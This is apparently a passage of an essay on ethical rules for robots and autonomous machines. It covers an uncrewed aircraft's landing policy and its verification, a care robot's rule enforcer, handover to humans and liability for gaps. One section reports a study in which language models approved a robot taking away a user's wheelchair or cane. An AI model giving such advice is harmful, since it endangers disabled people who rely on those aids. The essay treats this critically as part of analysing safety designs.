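The aircraft turns left. In another example, it is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people or on an empty public road. People rank highest, so it rules out the field with people. The other two options tie because both might damage critical infrastructure, but landing in the field with power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

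These choices seem right, and the method takes very little computation once the plans have labels. But the policy records only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or severe the violation is. If the left turn were blocked, the aircraft would turn right, even if doing so was certain to hit the member of staff and another plan had only a tiny chance of hitting the other aircraft.

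The ranking also varies with the context. Dennis and colleagues' general list treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property, but the runway policy reverses this order, perhaps because broken runway lights endanger others. People therefore have to write a policy for each context, such as taxiing or landing, and the researchers assume that the designer knows every context. The unforeseen circumstances they consider are therefore unexpected events in expected contexts.

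Dennis and colleagues checked the policy in a scenario where another aircraft keeps flying towards the uncrewed one. A program explored 54 states of the model, taking 21 to 25 seconds for each property. The check showed that if the chosen plan might violate a concern, every untried alternative might violate one at least as serious. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, add that the aircraft picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". That qualification matters because the researchers had written the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, say that researchers have hardly explored how a machine could gather the evidence for such answers itself.

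Others have built on this work. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, not only when the system chooses a plan.

The policy wouldn't have stopped the vacuum cleaner from disrupting the funeral, though. The aircraft uses the policy only when it has no plan or its plan is failing, and both are physical signs. The vacuum cleaner had a plan for leaves on a carpet, and that plan was working.

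### Enforcing rules during operation

Engineers can check a robot's rules before anyone uses it, and they can also have a program apply the rules while the robot works. De Sanctis and colleagues built such a program, called an enforcer, which runs alongside the robot's ordinary software. It turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising" and looks up what the rules require. If a rule applies, the enforcer sends the robot a task that overrides whatever the robot had planned.

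The robot for diabetic patients has nine rules of the same kind as ALMI's, and each includes its own scope. Some apply only during training, some only at mealtime and some at any time. People can replace the rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software.

The researchers tested the enforcer on 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions. It gave the expected response every time, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Working through the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of this. In a separate test with up to 60 rules of 20 clauses each, the time for this step grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth wouldn't noticeably slow a household robot with a dozen rules.

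The test doesn't show whether a robot can recognise the conditions, because a program supplied them directly. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype couldn't yet handle time limits.

The expected response was also just whatever the rules said. One rule applies when a patient stops exercising. Normally the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

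- if she did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages her
- if it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do
- if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse

The program considers each exception only if the previous ones apply. It would therefore show the next exercise to a patient who completes all her repetitions and then gets chest pains, and the test would count this as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and they say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. That division may be reasonable, but somebody has to make sure that the ordinary software does deal with them.

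They assume that the rules are complete, so they call the robot's state "ethics-respectful" when no rule applies. If the rules have a gap, the state may really be what they call "ethics-disregarding". The enforcer can't distinguish the two, since no rule applies in either. The researchers looked for gaps by interviewing four academics who had published on such rules, but a nurse might have thought to ask about the chest pains.

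### Does the machine have to be complete?

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, sets a much higher standard. He calls an agent ethically complete if it can deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer didn't anticipate. He thinks that rules fixed in advance will cope badly with new situations, and he criticises the aircraft's policy for assuming that somebody has foreseen the context. That criticism is fair, but he is wrong to say that the method assumes only one possible plan, since the aircraft on the runway chose among three.

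Every restricted theory fails Nallur's test, because its designers deliberately leave some situations out of its scope. The test seems too demanding for a vacuum cleaner, and people don't pass it either. It would be more reasonable to require that the rules work well within their scope and that the machine acts tolerably outside it.

But "everywhere else" includes every situation that nobody has thought of, so the default action has to be acceptable in nearly all of them. This is a weaker version of Nallur's demand. A vacuum cleaner can almost meet it by switching itself off, but a car can't, because the same action won't be safe on a motorway, on a level crossing and with a pedestrian trapped underneath. A restricted theory is easiest to defend for machines with a good default action, and these are mostly slow, weak machines that nobody urgently depends on.

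Nallur suggests that ethics for particular domains could be a step towards ethical machines, so he may not object to a restricted theory for now.

### Handing over to a person

Handover works only if somebody is there, is paying attention and has time to act. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a passenger might need to look up and understand what is happening. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, can read its message two hours later.

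People find it hard to keep watching a reliable machine because it gives them very little to do. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been looking at her phone. Telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to solve this, so a designer should prefer handovers that don't require anyone to have been watching.

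The person the robot hands over to may also be absent. Several of De Sanctis and colleagues' rules end with the robot alerting a nurse, but no rule covers what it should do if the nurse doesn't come. This could easily happen on a night shift with one nurse for 40 residents. The robot needs a further rule, such as repeating the alert after three minutes and then calling someone outside the building.

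Staff who can handle ordinary requests may be overwhelmed when many machines leave their scope at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that the answers came late, and stationary taxis added to the traffic jams. Nallur had similarly argued that waiting for human decisions in large accidents could slow down rescue and treatment.

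### Asking a language model

A robot could instead consult a large language model on a remote computer. The model doesn't get tired or distracted, and it can answer many robots at once.

A robot whose ethical rules run on another computer needs a network connection. De Sanctis and colleagues ran their enforcer on a workstation, which exchanged messages with the robot over a local network in about 3.4 milliseconds. A robot built like this would lose its rules whenever the network failed, unless it kept a copy on board. A large model on the internet often takes seconds to answer, which is fast enough when someone refuses their medication but too slow when a child is running towards a robot mower.

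The model's advice may also be bad. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that language models approved of a robot taking away a user's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Those models are old and newer ones may do better, but a simple robot can't check the advice it gets from any model. The model also can't check the robot's description of the situation. If the robot mistakenly reports leaves on a carpet, the model will probably tell it to vacuum them up.

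A designer can reduce the danger by letting the model make the robot more cautious but never less. The model could stop a mower, for example, but couldn't cancel the rule that stops it for warm objects. The model's mistakes would then cause only needless stops. This works well where stopping is harmless. For the diabetic patient, it isn't obvious which action is the cautious one, so the designer has to decide that in advance. The model shouldn't be able to prevent the robot from alerting a nurse.

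All of this depends on the robot knowing when to ask. It could avoid relying on its own judgement by sending a picture to the model before every run, but the family might not want pictures of their bedrooms to leave the house.

### Who answers for a gap

Charisi and colleagues observe that a machine has no motivation of its own to behave ethically, so that motivation comes from its designers, its users and the regulators. When the rules have a gap, it seems fair to look first at whoever could most easily have found or closed it.

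The designer should answer for gaps inside the scope she has stated, and for stating a scope that nobody can keep to. A manual that excludes homes with children, pets or visitors would protect the manufacturer from complaints but would protect few other people. An owner who ignores a reasonable limit, such as a warning not to mow at night, is responsible if the mower injures a hedgehog. An operator such as a nursing home must make sure someone answers the robot's alerts. Regulators answer for what their standards leave out. If they don't require reports of unsafe stops, for example, it is harder for anyone to learn from those stops.

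*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* gives a good reason to doubt that designers can share responsibility for a machine's rules just by having the people affected approve them. Its example is a simulated smart home that was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people if there was a fire at night. The home's rules came from the principle of double effect, which, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one.

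The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a slightly bad means to a very good end. The house did not evacuate them, because the rule about means forbids using a bad means even when the overall value is positive, as it was here (9).

Specialists in machine ethics wrote these rules without noticing the problem. A resident who read them and signed a form would probably have missed it too, so her signature wouldn't make the result her fault. The researchers now also test particular scenarios, for example by checking that the house evacuates in a fire whatever else is going on.

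Records help to settle who should have done what. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar wanted some machines to carry an "ethical black box" that stores their moral decisions for investigators, and UN News reports that the new driving rules require data storage and continuous monitoring. But a machine can record only what it detects. The vacuum cleaner's record of the funeral would show a routine carpet cleaning, so the manufacturer would learn about the leaves only if the family complained.

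The European Union's new product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. It is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damaged property, so it would offer little help to a girl who has lost a ring of leaves.

Perhaps nobody is to blame for the first ruined funeral. The manufacturer could hardly have foreseen it, and the parents had no reason to think about the cleaning schedule that afternoon. But once the family has complained, the manufacturer knows about the gap, and only the manufacturer can close it in every home at once. If it does nothing and a second funeral is ruined, it can't claim that it could hardly have foreseen the problem.
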